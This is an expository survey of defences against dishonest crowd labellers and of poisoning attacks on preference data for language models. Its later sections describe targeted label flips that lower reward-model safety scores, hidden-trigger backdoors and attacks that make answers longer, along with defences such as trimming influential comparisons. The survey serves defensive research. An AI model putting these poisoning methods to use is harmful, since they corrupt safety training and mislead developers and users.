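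The organiser also has to say which groups count. If we can choose a group after seeing the mistakes, any set of labels with at least 30 mistakes contains a group of 30 messages that are all mislabelled. By that standard, random errors look as bad as the fraudster's. A useful measure would include only groups that the organiser can describe without knowing which labels are wrong, such as messages from the same sender or with nearly the same wording.

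## Defences that assume nothing about the bad labellers, 2014 to 2026

Most of the defences so far assume that bad labellers behave in a particular way, such as making errors at a fixed rate, so a labeller who behaves differently can defeat them. From 2014, several groups of researchers tried to avoid this weakness by making assumptions only about the honest labellers. The others may give any answers, know the correct labels and the organiser's method, and coordinate with each other.

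These defences still have to define an honest labeller. Some assume that honest labellers never make mistakes, or that only a few of them do. Others assume that honest labellers follow the one-coin model, or that they agree with the organiser on average. Every defence also needs either a limit on the number of dishonest labellers or some trusted answers.

### When honest and dishonest labellers look the same

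Suppose an honest labeller and an adversary mark the same messages as spam or legitimate, and the adversary reverses every answer the honest labeller gives. Each message then has one vote for each label. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) use this case in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* to introduce a proof that covers every method that combines labels without outside information about the labellers. A method that picks the right labels when the first labeller is honest will pick the wrong ones when the second is honest, so it can do no better than guess.

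Five adversaries can mirror five honest labellers in the same way, and a larger group can do it with five accounts and leave the rest unused. Two different truths then produce the same data, as in Kearns and Li's proof about malicious noise.

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, studied crowds in which honest labellers follow the one-coin model and almost half of the labellers may do anything. They found a case with exactly half of each kind in which two explanations fit the labellers' rates of agreement equally well. In one, the first half are accurate and make errors independently, while the second half are less accurate and may make errors together. In the other, the two halves swap roles. Everyone is right more than half the time in both explanations, so knowing that every labeller is better than a coin toss doesn't show which half is honest.

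*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) presents a method that could in principle tolerate a dishonest majority. With M labellers and K categories, the limit is M − K² adversaries, or six out of ten when there are two categories. The method assumes that the adversaries don't see the honest labellers' answers, but this assumption isn't enough to show which group is honest. Suppose the four honest labellers are each right 80% of the time, and the six adversaries know the truth and are each wrong 80% of the time, independently of one another. The adversaries' answers would look exactly like those of six honest labellers if every true label were reversed. The organiser needs other information to rule out that possibility.

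If two groups of labellers contradict each other on every message, one trusted answer, from a message the organiser has checked personally, shows which group is lying. One answer is enough only because the liars lie about every message. If they lie about only 30 messages in 1,000, checking one message at random has a 3% chance of catching them.

### Penalising disagreement

Jagabathula and colleagues score labellers by how often they disagree with others, an approach they first presented in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014). It ignores messages on which everyone agrees. For each other message, the simpler of their two methods splits one penalty equally among the labellers who answered "spam" and another equally among those who answered "legitimate". If four labellers answer "spam" and one answers "legitimate", the four get a quarter of a penalty each and the fifth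 gets a whole one. A labeller's score is their average penalty over the disputed messages they labelled.

This works against some simple habits, such as answering "spam" to everything. If a fifth of the labellers do this, the honest labellers receive lower penalties on average only if their average accuracy exceeds 62.5%. The required accuracy is higher when most messages are spam, because the people who always answer "spam" are then usually right.

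It fails against our two colluders, who mislabel only the 30 messages of the fraud campaign and work alongside three honest labellers who are each right 80% of the time. About 503 of the 1,000 messages get conflicting labels, and the honest labellers caused most of the conflicts. The average penalty is 0.48 for an honest labeller and 0.28 for a colluder, so an organiser who dismissed the two labellers with the highest penalties would dismiss two honest ones.

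A large group of adversaries can also defeat the simpler method by mislabelling everything. Suppose 300 honest labellers each label ten of the 1,000 messages correctly, giving every message three honest labels, and ten adversaries mislabel all 1,000. On each message, an honest labeller gets a penalty of 1/3 and an adversary gets 1/10. A majority vote gets every message wrong, and so does EM if it starts from that vote.

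The second method gives each penalty to a single labeller instead of dividing it. It chooses whom to penalise so that the penalties are spread as evenly as possible across the crowd, and it scores labellers by their totals. In the last example, the ten adversaries have to share 1,000 penalties for their false answers, or 100 each. The 300 honest labellers share another 1,000, or three or four each. To label a message, the method compares the totals of the two people it penalised for that message and accepts the answer of the one with the lower total, which in this example is always correct.

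Jagabathula and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that any strategy can do to this method. If honest labellers never err and k accounts are dishonest, the number of wrong labels is at most the sum of the 2k largest totals that the honest labellers would have if all their answers were disputed. With ten adversaries in this crowd, the limit is 20 × 4 = 80 messages. It rises to 140 if 5% of the honest labellers make mistakes.

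Even if only 80 labels are wrong, they could include every campaign message. But the most obvious attack, in which the ten adversaries mislabel only the 30 campaign messages, fails. Each adversary gets three penalties, while the honest labellers can share theirs so that nobody has more than one. If the adversaries had 30 accounts, they would also have one penalty each, and the method would have to choose the label of every campaign message at random.

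The number of accounts an attacker needs also depends on how the organiser assigns messages. If nine honest people provide all the honest labels for the campaign, nine adversaries can each label the same messages as one of them and give the opposite answers, and no method can then do better than guessing. If the organiser assigns messages at random, about 79 of the 300 honest labellers will see at least one campaign message, so the same attack takes about 79 accounts.

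The guarantee is much less useful when honest people make ordinary mistakes. In our group of five, every honest labeller is wrong on a fifth of the messages. The method has about 1,006 penalties to give out and can spread them almost evenly, at about 201 per person. The totals then don't help us choose between the two answers to any disputed message.

The researchers also tested both methods on five sets of labels from real workers. They removed up to ten of the worst-scoring workers and combined the remaining labels in six ways. When workers judged whether documents were relevant to a topic, removing two of the 68 workers raised the accuracy of majority voting from 74.3% to 80.5%, and removing six raised the accuracy of EM from 70.2% to 81.2%. On Snow and colleagues' sentence pairs, majority voting improved only from 91.9% to 92.5%.

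These figures are optimistic because they come from whichever number of removals turned out best. An organiser without the correct labels couldn't make that choice, although the researchers report that the results didn't depend much on it. Many of the workers they removed had given nearly the same answer to everything or had answered without regard to the truth. Some had recognised only one of the two categories reliably. The tests therefore show that the scores can find careless or biased workers, but they provide little evidence about strategic ones.

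### Looking for errors that occur together

Kleindessner and Awasthi start from the formula for how often two labellers agree, which we used earlier to estimate accuracies. They add a term for errors that are not independent:

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + 2c₁₂.

Here c₁₂ is the covariance, which is positive if the two labellers tend to make errors on the same items. If one of them follows the one-coin model, the covariance is zero whatever the other does, because a labeller who is equally likely to err on every item is no more likely to err on the items the other gets wrong. An honest labeller's agreement with an adversary therefore gives a correct estimate of the adversary's average accuracy.

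The method requires that at least n/2 + 2 of the n labellers follow the one-coin model and are right more than half the time, so up to 48 labellers in a crowd of 100 can label arbitrarily, but only two in a crowd of eight.

The algorithm picks three labellers, assumes they are honest and solves for their accuracies. It then uses these to calculate everyone else's accuracy and all the covariances. It repeats this with other groups of three, looking for a solution in which at least n/2 + 2 labellers have covariances close to zero with everyone. If the agreement rates are exact, only one such solution can exist. This is because any two sets of n/2 + 2 labellers share at least four members, and the agreement rates among those four determine their accuracies, which determine everyone else's.

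Our example needs three more honest labellers to meet the requirement, which makes six honest labellers and two colluders. Each colluder is right 97% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 94.2% of messages, but they agree on all of them, and the difference of 5.8 percentage points reveals the collusion.

Kleindessner and Awasthi suggest two ways to use the results. The organiser can count only the labellers who seem to err independently, giving each the usual weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), or count everyone with a weight of 2p − 1, which favours very accurate labellers less strongly. The table compares both methods with giving all eight labellers the usual weights, assuming that the organiser knows everyone's accuracy exactly.

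| Votes counted | Expected errors in the 30 campaign messages | Expected errors in the other 970 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight labellers, weight ln(p/(1 − p)) | 22.1 | 0.1 | 22.2 |
| All eight labellers, weight 2p − 1 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 11.9 |
| Only the six who err independently | 1.7 | 56.2 | 57.9 |

Excluding the colluders saves nearly all of the campaign, but it throws away 2,000 labels, 97% of them correct, and the total number of errors more than doubles. An organiser who judged the defence by overall accuracy would reject it.

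A single strategic labeller produces no such covariance. If six labellers are honest and one mislabels only the campaign, every covariance is zero, because each pair includes at least one honest labeller. The strategic labeller keeps a weight of 3.48, and about a third of the campaign gets through.

Small targets are also hard to detect. If the campaign had only three messages, the colluders' agreement would be just 0.6 percentage points higher than expected. In 1,000 messages, chance errors in the estimates of their accuracy would hide that. Colluders could also offset their shared errors with separate ones, but to bring their covariance to zero, each would have to mislabel about 143 other messages, which would reduce their accuracy to 83% and their weight by more than half. They would still get about a third of the campaign through.

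The guarantee for the accuracy estimates improves slowly as data accumulate. If every agreement rate is within β of its true value, the error in the estimated accuracies is at most proportional to the fourth root of β. Since β shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items, halving the bound takes 256 times as many items. The actual errors may be much smaller than the bound.

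### Discarding extreme estimates

Kleindessner and Awasthi's method works best when each labeller labels many of the same items as the others, but on large projects most pairs of labellers have no items in common. Ma and Olshevsky (2020) designed a method for this situation in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*.

They call 2p − 1 a labeller's skill. By the earlier formula, the rate at which two honest labellers agree gives the product of their skills, so dividing that product by an estimate of one labeller's skill gives an estimate of the other's. Each colleague who shares items with a labeller therefore provides an estimate of that labeller's skill, but the estimate from an adversary may be wildly wrong.

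The method discards the F highest and F lowest estimates of a labeller's skill, averages the rest, and repeats this for every labeller until the estimates stop changing. Suppose seven colleagues give estimates of 0.02, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.64 and 2.50 for one labeller. With F = 2, the method keeps the middle three and sets the labeller's skill at about 0.60, an accuracy of 80%. The outliers, 0.02 and 2.50, have no effect, however extreme they are. The calculation ignores signs at first, and a later step identifies labellers who are right less than half the time.

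Ma and Olshevsky prove exactly when this recovers the honest labellers' skills. No labeller may share items with more than F adversaries, and the network of shared items must be well connected. Roughly, for any two separate groups of labellers, at least one must include someone who shares items with 2F + 1 or more people outside that group. Otherwise adversaries in central positions could cut one part of the network off from the rest.

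If the organiser forms the network at random, the proof covers an adversary share of about 1/(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of labellers. This share falls towards zero as the crowd grows, so the guarantee doesn't cover any fixed percentage of adversaries in crowds of unlimited size. But the fall is extremely slow. By this formula, the share drops from about 26% for 1,000 labellers to 16% for ten billion, which is more than the population of the Earth.

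In tests on real data, the method coped with many more adversaries. The researchers took 17 public datasets and replaced randomly chosen workers with simulated adversaries, up to about half of the workforce. Each adversary labelled about half of the items. Adversaries who labelled the same item gave the same answer, and these shared answers were right only 10% of the time. The researchers had found in simulations that this kind of attack did the most damage to the methods they compared.

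Their method had lower error than majority voting and 11 other methods on 16 of the 17 datasets. The exception was a small dataset about surprise in news headlines, where ordinary workers were wrong slightly more than half the time on average. On five large datasets, only their method could handle adversaries making up around half of the workers. With no adversaries present, some of the other methods did better on some datasets.

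The error on the large datasets stayed at about 10% for most numbers of adversaries because the method gave the adversaries negative weights, counting their answers as evidence for the opposite label. The adversaries were right 10% of the time, so reversing their answers gave an error rate of 10%, and most of the correct labels came from these reversed answers. This affects how far we can generalise from the tests.

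Strategic labellers don't provide this help. In simulations where a quarter of the workers were adversaries, the method's error was near zero when the adversaries always lied, rose to about 35% when they were right half the time, and fell back to zero when they always told the truth. These adversaries made their errors on randomly chosen items, so the simulations don't show whether error would also fall with adversaries who choose which items to lie about.

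With our six honest labellers and two colluders, the method would estimate everyone's accuracy correctly, including the colluders' 97%. It then weights votes by ln(p/(1 − p)), so the colluders would get about 22 of the 30 campaign messages through, as in the first row of the table. Discarding extreme estimates stops adversaries from distorting other people's scores, but they can still misuse a high score they have earned.

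### A few ratings from the organiser

An organiser who can check some items personally may be able to cope even if most labellers are dishonest. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) suppose that each item has a quality between 0 and 1 and that the organiser wants a list of the best items. Only a fraction α of the raters need to be reliable, meaning that their ratings match the organiser's on average and their errors are independent, while the others may behave in any way.

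If a quarter of the raters are reliable, the others can form three groups of the same size, each copying the pattern of the reliable ratings but shuffling the items. The organiser then sees four equally consistent groups with four different lists. If a fraction α of the raters are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups as large as the reliable one, so the organiser needs relatively few trusted ratings to find a good one.

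The difficulty is finding the groups. On a large project, two raters will almost never have rated the same item, so the organiser can't compare them directly. The researchers' method has four steps:

1. Assign each rater k randomly chosen items.
2. For each rater, estimate which items they would put on their own list of the best. Choose these lists to fit the ratings as well as possible, while limiting how much the lists can vary across the crowd. This limit makes raters with similar opinions share information.
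3. Have the organiser rate a random sample of items, and pick the fraction α of the lists that score best on that sample.
4. Average those lists, and convert the result into a single list.

Each rater's list has the same maximum length. Without this rule, a spammer could gain influence over honest raters by giving top marks to half the items when only a tenth deserve them.

If the list contains a fraction β of all items and its average quality may fall short of the best possible by ε, the number of ratings per rater grows in proportion to 1/(βα³ε⁴). The number of ratings by the organiser grows roughly as 1/(βε²) times a logarithm. The proof leaves out constant factors, so the figures in the table, which are for a list of half of all items, show only how the two requirements change.

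| Reliable raters (α) | Permitted shortfall (ε) | Ratings per rater, up to a constant | Ratings by the organiser, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 10,000 | 150 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 160,000 | 740 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 1,280,000 | 880 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 2,560,000 | 3,500 |

Neither number depends on project size, as long as there are about as many raters as items. The organiser's share is quite practical, because the same few hundred or few thousand ratings would be enough for a million items or a billion. It is also close to the minimum any method needs, at least when α is no larger than β.

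The raters' share is far too large for most projects. Halving the proportion of reliable raters multiplies it by eight, and halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that the number of ratings needed might grow only with ln(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²). For the second row of the table, that would be about 140 instead of 160,000.

*Semi-verified Learning from the Crowd with Pairwise Comparisons* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) applied a similar idea to training classifiers. Most of the labellers may be adversarial, and the rest make Massart errors, whose probability varies by item but stays below one half. The learner can also ask a trusted source a limited number of questions.

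Suppose an email provider uses Steinhardt and colleagues' method to select legitimate messages for training a filter. Half of all mail is legitimate, and the method selects that many messages. With ε at 0.1, up to 10% of the selected messages may be spam. A fraud campaign that makes up 3% of all mail would be only 6% of the selection, so the method could select every message in the campaign without violating its guarantee.

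To guarantee that no more than a tenth of the campaign gets in, the provider would have to reduce ε to 0.006. The organiser would then need to supply about 490 times as many ratings, and each rater about 77,000 times as many. Checking a few of the invoices directly would work much better if the provider already suspected them, but the campaign is dangerous because nobody has yet singled it out.

### Guarantees for a single prediction

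A limit on the total number of errors can't protect a group that is smaller than the limit. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) instead gives a guarantee for each prediction. It certifies that the prediction is correct, even if the adversary knows in advance which message the filter will classify and aims the whole attack at it. Earlier methods could certify that an attack of a given size would not change a prediction, but not that the prediction was correct.

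The organiser first sets a budget, the largest number of training examples that an adversary might have corrupted. Suppose the budget is 30 out of 1,000, and one of the candidate rules is right about every message. That rule disagrees with at most 30 of the training labels. The learner keeps every candidate that disagrees with 30 labels or fewer. If all of them classify a new message the same way, that answer must be correct, because the right rule is among them. If they differ, the learner makes no prediction.

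Suppose the colluders get all 30 campaign messages labelled as legitimate, and all the other labels are correct. A filter that passes the invoice disagrees with no labels. The right filter disagrees with 30, which is still within the budget. The two filters classify the next false invoice differently, so the learner doesn't certify either answer. The provider can then have a person check the message, whereas the method of fewest disagreements would have delivered it given the same labels.

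The budget has to be large enough. If the organiser set it at 29, the learner would eliminate the right filter and could certify the invoice as legitimate. The organiser can't work out the correct budget from the answers, so it has to be based on something else, such as a limit on how many labels any small group of accounts can supply.

A larger budget is safer but leaves more messages without a prediction. Suppose the candidates include, for each newsletter, a filter that treats it as spam and is right about everything else. With a budget of 30, the learner can't certify a newsletter that appears 30 times or fewer in the training data, even if every label is correct. An adversary who mislabels half the copies can also block certification of a newsletter that appears up to 60 times.

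Honest mistakes also count against the budget. The majority vote of our three honest labellers is wrong on about 104 of the 1,000 messages, so the budget would have to exceed 104 to cover any deliberate errors as well. Balcan and colleagues also study the case in which no candidate rule is perfect, but a certificate then can't guarantee that a prediction is correct in the same simple sense.

Instead of listing all the candidates, the learner can run two searches for each new message. It finds the rule with the fewest disagreements among those that classify the message as spam, does the same among those that classify it as legitimate, and checks whether both rules are within the budget. Angluin and Laird proved that this search is NP-hard for some families of rules. Balcan and colleagues give faster algorithms for linear separators when the items follow a regular distribution, such as a bell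 curve.

If the budget covers all the errors, 30 false labels can't make the filter certify the invoice as legitimate. They can still force the provider to have someone review it, and that person has to recognise the fraud.

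## Preference labels for language models, 2023 to 2026

Unlike most fraudulent emails, a chatbot's advice or poem rarely has one correct label, so developers of language models ask labellers to read a prompt and two answers and pick the better answer. Each choice is a preference label. Developers use these labels to train chatbots to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, so someone who controls enough of the labels could make a chatbot less helpful or less safe.

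### From choices to rewards

The usual model of these choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, called its reward. If r(y) and r(z) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(labeller prefers y to z) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

If the two answers have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to choose either. If y's reward is higher by 1, the labeller has a 73% chance of choosing y, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%.

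Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the labels in two stages. First, developers train a reward model to estimate the reward of any answer. A language model turns the prompt and answer into thousands of features, and the reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Then the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

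Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It calculates rewards from the chatbot's own probabilities:

r(y) = β × ln(probability of y after training/probability of y before training) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant is the same for both answers, so it cancels when we compare them. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the first answer and halves that of the second. The gap in rewards is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. If labellers nearly always prefer the first answer, training will push the probabilities much further apart.

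A preference label affects the gradient for a reward model's weights in the same way as a spam label does in logistic regression. If the model gives an answer a 90% chance of winning, flipping a label from that answer to the other one changes the gradient by the difference between the two answers' features, multiplied by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. If the chance were 60%, the multiplier would be 0.4 + 0.6, which is also 1. As long as the features stay fixed, an attacker or a defender can calculate the effect of a flip on the gradient before training begins.

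### Older models of error in a new form

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers often disagree when two answers are about equally good, so an unusual choice needn't be a mistake. We can add uniform noise by flipping each choice with probability e, as in the model for spam labels.

Developers can allow for random labelling errors with label smoothing, which treats the chosen answer as the better one with probability 1 − e. With e at 3%, training on a single comparison stops widening the gap between the two answers' rewards once it reaches ln(0.97/0.03), or 3.48. Without smoothing, the gap would keep growing indefinitely. But smoothing hardly weakens a deliberate flip. Whichever comparison the attacker picks, flipping its label changes the loss gradient with respect to that gap by 0.94, compared with 1 without smoothing.

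We can give each labeller a separate reliability by multiplying the gap in rewards by an ability α:

P(labeller prefers y to z) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(r(y) − r(z)))).

This is the GLAD formula with the reward gap replacing the item's ease. A labeller with α = 0 is a spammer, and one with a negative α is a consistent liar. A strategic labeller can get a high α by labelling ordinary comparisons accurately, then lie about a few that matter.

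To estimate α, the organiser has to know which labeller made each choice and have something to compare that choice with. The standard training formulas use records that contain only a prompt, two answers and a choice, without the labeller's identity. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used datasets.

When a comparison has only one label, the organiser has no other label to check it against. If the organiser has kept the labellers' names, the reward model's prediction can partly replace the missing label, as the classifier's prediction did in Raykar and colleagues' method. Without names, the organiser cannot tell which labels came from the same labeller, and so can only look for individual comparisons that seem suspicious.

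### A few well-chosen labels

Researchers began publishing attacks on preference labels in 2023. That year, Rando and Tramèr corrupted the reward model so that a chatbot would produce prohibited content whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt (summarised in Duan, Yao and colleagues, *The Alignment Illusion*, 2025). In RankPoison, also from 2023, a labeller flips choices to make a chatbot's answers longer.

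PoisonBench (2024) is a set of tests for such attacks. It showed that even small amounts of poisoned preference data could change a model's behaviour, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025). Models often responded to variations of the trigger that were absent from training, which makes such an attack harder to find by searching for a fixed phrase.

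In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared random label flips with flips chosen to weaken safety. They trained reward models with one billion and three billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons. To choose the flips, they looked for features inside a reward model that distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones, and ranked the comparisons by how strongly these features favoured the chosen answer. This method assumes an attacker who can see the whole dataset and flip any label in it.

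The table shows the smaller model's scores on a standard test, where a higher score means that the model ranks answers better.

| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, chosen flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
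| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

Flipping about 510 well-chosen labels lowered the safety score by nine points, whereas flipping ten times as many at random hardly changed it. With 5% of labels flipped, the deliberately poisoned model also had a better chat score than the randomly poisoned one. A developer who tested only ordinary conversation would probably choose the less safe model. The larger model showed the same pattern. Its safety score fell from 94.9 to 86.9 with 0.5% of labels flipped and to 75.1 with 5%.

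Developers can use the same ranking to clean a dataset. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 4% of comparisons, whose labels did least to support safe answers, and the smaller model's safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2. But they looked specifically for features related to safety. An organiser who doesn't know what an attacker wants to change would have to decide which features to examine.

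### The same model from fewer flips

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few labels a dishonest labeller could flip and still produce a particular reward model. The labeller can see every comparison and label but can't change the prompts or answers. Their method starts with a successful attack and searches for a smaller set of flips with the same effect.

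There are usually many such sets, because the labels affect a reward model with fixed features only through one total for each feature. For answer length, the total is the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's length, added up over all comparisons. Any two sets of labels that give the same total for every feature produce the same reward model.

Suppose length is the only feature, and three honest labellers judge each of three comparisons. The two answers differ by 200 words in the first comparison and by 100 words in the second and third. All the labellers prefer the shorter answer each time. An attacker flips all six labels on the second and third comparisons. The table shows two ways to get the same total with fewer flips.

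| Attack | Flips on the 200-word comparison | Flips on each 100-word comparison | Total flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Spread across all three comparisons | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Cheapest | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Kusaka and colleagues get their upper estimate of the minimum number of flips by spreading the changes out, as in the second row, which gives four flips here. The spread-out attack works, but another attack may need fewer flips.

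The lower estimate assumes that every flip is as useful as the best one. In our example, this gives three flips, which is the true minimum. With many features, a flip that helps with one total may disturb another, so the true minimum can be higher than the lower estimate. In tests on artificial data, the two estimates differed by a factor of about three to four. They would be equal if the spread-out attack changed every label it touched by the same amount.

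An attacker has more freedom when there are many more comparisons than features. In the artificial data, attacks began to take less effort once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. With a fixed feature extractor, adding features therefore makes a reward model harder to attack.

The researchers then tested the method on three language models trained with DPO. They began with a RankPoison attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer. The table shows how many flips the method saved and how much longer the answers became than those of a model trained on the original labels.

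| Dataset | Model | Fewer flips | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 comparisons | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| | Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| | Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 comparisons | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| | Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| | Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

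The attack with fewer label flips should have had the same effect as the original, but on the larger dataset it was weaker for all three models. For Phi-3.5-mini, it used 30% fewer flips and had half the effect, so it wasn't clearly more efficient. The theory assumes that training changes only the weights on fixed features, whereas DPO changed the whole language model in these tests. The calculation can also give a fractional number of flips, which the attacker has to round. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 comparisons, the method didn't reduce the number of flips because the models had more features than there were training examples.

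The attacker also has more knowledge and access than a labeller usually would. On the larger dataset, the original attack takes about 8,000 flips, and the version that needs the fewest takes about 5,600. A person who labels a random tenth of the comparisons would receive only about 560 of the 5,600 that need flipping.

### How the cost grows with the dataset

Yang, Xu and Lai published two related studies in 2026. The earlier one, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculates what an attack on DPO requires. The attacker knows the dataset, the features and the training method, and chooses which preference labels to flip so that the developer trains a particular target model.

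If the labels are honest, their combined pull at the target's weights points away from the target. The attacker has to cancel that pull by flipping labels, and each flip contributes a fixed amount in a fixed direction. If the pull has a length of 10 and no flip can contribute more than 1, the attacker needs at least ten flips. Ten are enough only if each contributes the full 1 directly against the pull.

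In practice, the comparisons concern different subjects, so their flips pull in different directions. Yang and colleagues measure how closely the directions agree with a number μ, which is 1 if some pair of flips pulls along the same line and 0 if every pair is at right angles. When we square the length of a sum of K flips, each flip contributes at most 1, and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes at most μ. The attack is therefore impossible unless

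K + μK(K − 1) ≥ 10².

At least 21 flips are necessary when μ is 0.2, and at least 100 when μ is 0. The true numbers may be higher, because these figures assume that the dataset contains suitable comparisons. Finding an upper bound requires a specific set of flips that works. Such a set may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

The researchers developed two search methods and tested them on small parts of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test, they secretly chose seven of 50 labels to flip and used the result as the target. Both methods found exactly those seven. The model trained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target.

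The researchers built each target from a known set of flips, so the tests show that the methods can find an attack that exists, but not how many flips an attacker would need to reach a target chosen for other reasons. The models were also much simpler than a chatbot, since training adjusted only the weights on fixed features.

An attacker may be able to add whole comparisons instead of flipping existing labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reports a result by Nika and colleagues (2025) that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This is partly because doubling the dataset with the same mix of comparisons also doubles the honest pull, while each poisoned comparison can still contribute only a limited amount.

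A large dataset offers less protection if the attacker cares about one narrow subject. Suppose 300 of 100,000 comparisons concern one kind of dangerous request, and honest labellers always prefer the refusal. If the reward model uses separate features for this subject, flipping 151 labels, or 0.15% of the dataset, gives the dangerous answers a majority. With twice as many comparisons of every kind, the attacker needs about 300 flips, which is still 0.15%. The number of flips needed grows in proportion to the dataset, but it can be a very small share of it.

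### Discarding the most influential comparisons

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose that developers reduce the influence of some comparisons before training, namely those whose labels would do more damage than others if flipped. The defence scores each comparison based on how different the two answers' features are. Flipping the label doesn't change the score, so an attacker can't use flips to hide a comparison from the defence.

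The developer chooses K, the largest number of labels that an attacker might have flipped. The first version of the defence, Trim-K, discards the K comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. Neither version determines which labels are false, and the guarantee holds for any set of up to K flipped labels.

The guarantee limits how far the average pull in training can move from where honest labels would have put it. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, K is 30, the 30 highest scores are all 2 and the next highest is 0.5. Discarding the 30 highest-scoring comparisons leaves 970. The attacker may have flipped up to 30 labels among these, which can shift the average by at most 30 × 0.5/970, or about 0.015. The general formula allows up to another 0.075 for the honest information lost by discarding comparisons, so the total limit is about 0.09.

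Without any defence, the attacker could shift the average by at most 30 × 2/1,000, or 0.06. The general guarantee is therefore weaker with the defence than without it. This holds for any set of scores, because the limit without a defence is one of the terms in the limit with one. Trimming can still help when losing the discarded comparisons does much less harm than the upper limit allows, for instance because they contained roughly the same information as the rest.

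Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured the distance between each model's probabilities and those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring comparisons, ordinary DPO had a distance of 0.155. Trimming reduced it to 0.018 and the softer version to 0.064. This is the best case for trimming, because the attacker targeted the comparisons that trimming discards.

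The defence helped much less against one of the targeted attacks from the earlier study. With only a penalty for moving away from the original model, the distance was 0.130. Adding trimming reduced it to 0.118, and adding the softer version, to 0.123.

With 20% or 30% of labels flipped, the versions with a penalty did better than ordinary DPO on all three datasets tested. With fewer flips, changing the training could do more harm than good. The developer also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the defence discards or weakens more honest data than necessary.

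### People who contradict themselves

These studies compare poisoned labels with an original set that they treat as clean, but real labellers often contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in the PRISM dataset and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

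One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two differently worded requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100 for one and 0 for the other. The researchers suggest that people often have no settled opinion and form one when asked, so their answer depends on what they happen to notice.

In PluriHarms, people with below-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so the errors didn't simply cancel out. Labellers' demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so an organiser couldn't avoid it by selecting labellers on those traits.

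The inconsistency rate in PluriHarms comes from only seven pairs of prompts, rated by 100 people. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will automatically look consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent people would improve a reward model. The participants also rated single items, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers.

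When honest labellers are this inconsistent, a strategic labeller is hard to detect. Suppose honest labellers choose the more permissive answer in 40% of comparisons about dangerous requests. A strategic labeller who wants a more permissive chatbot chooses it in 60%, and labels all other comparisons like everyone else. If each person labels 30 comparisons about dangerous requests, honest labellers will average 12 permissive choices and the strategic labeller 18. About 2% of honest labellers would also reach 18 or more by chance, so in a workforce of 500 honest people, about 11 would look as suspicious as a typical strategic labeller.

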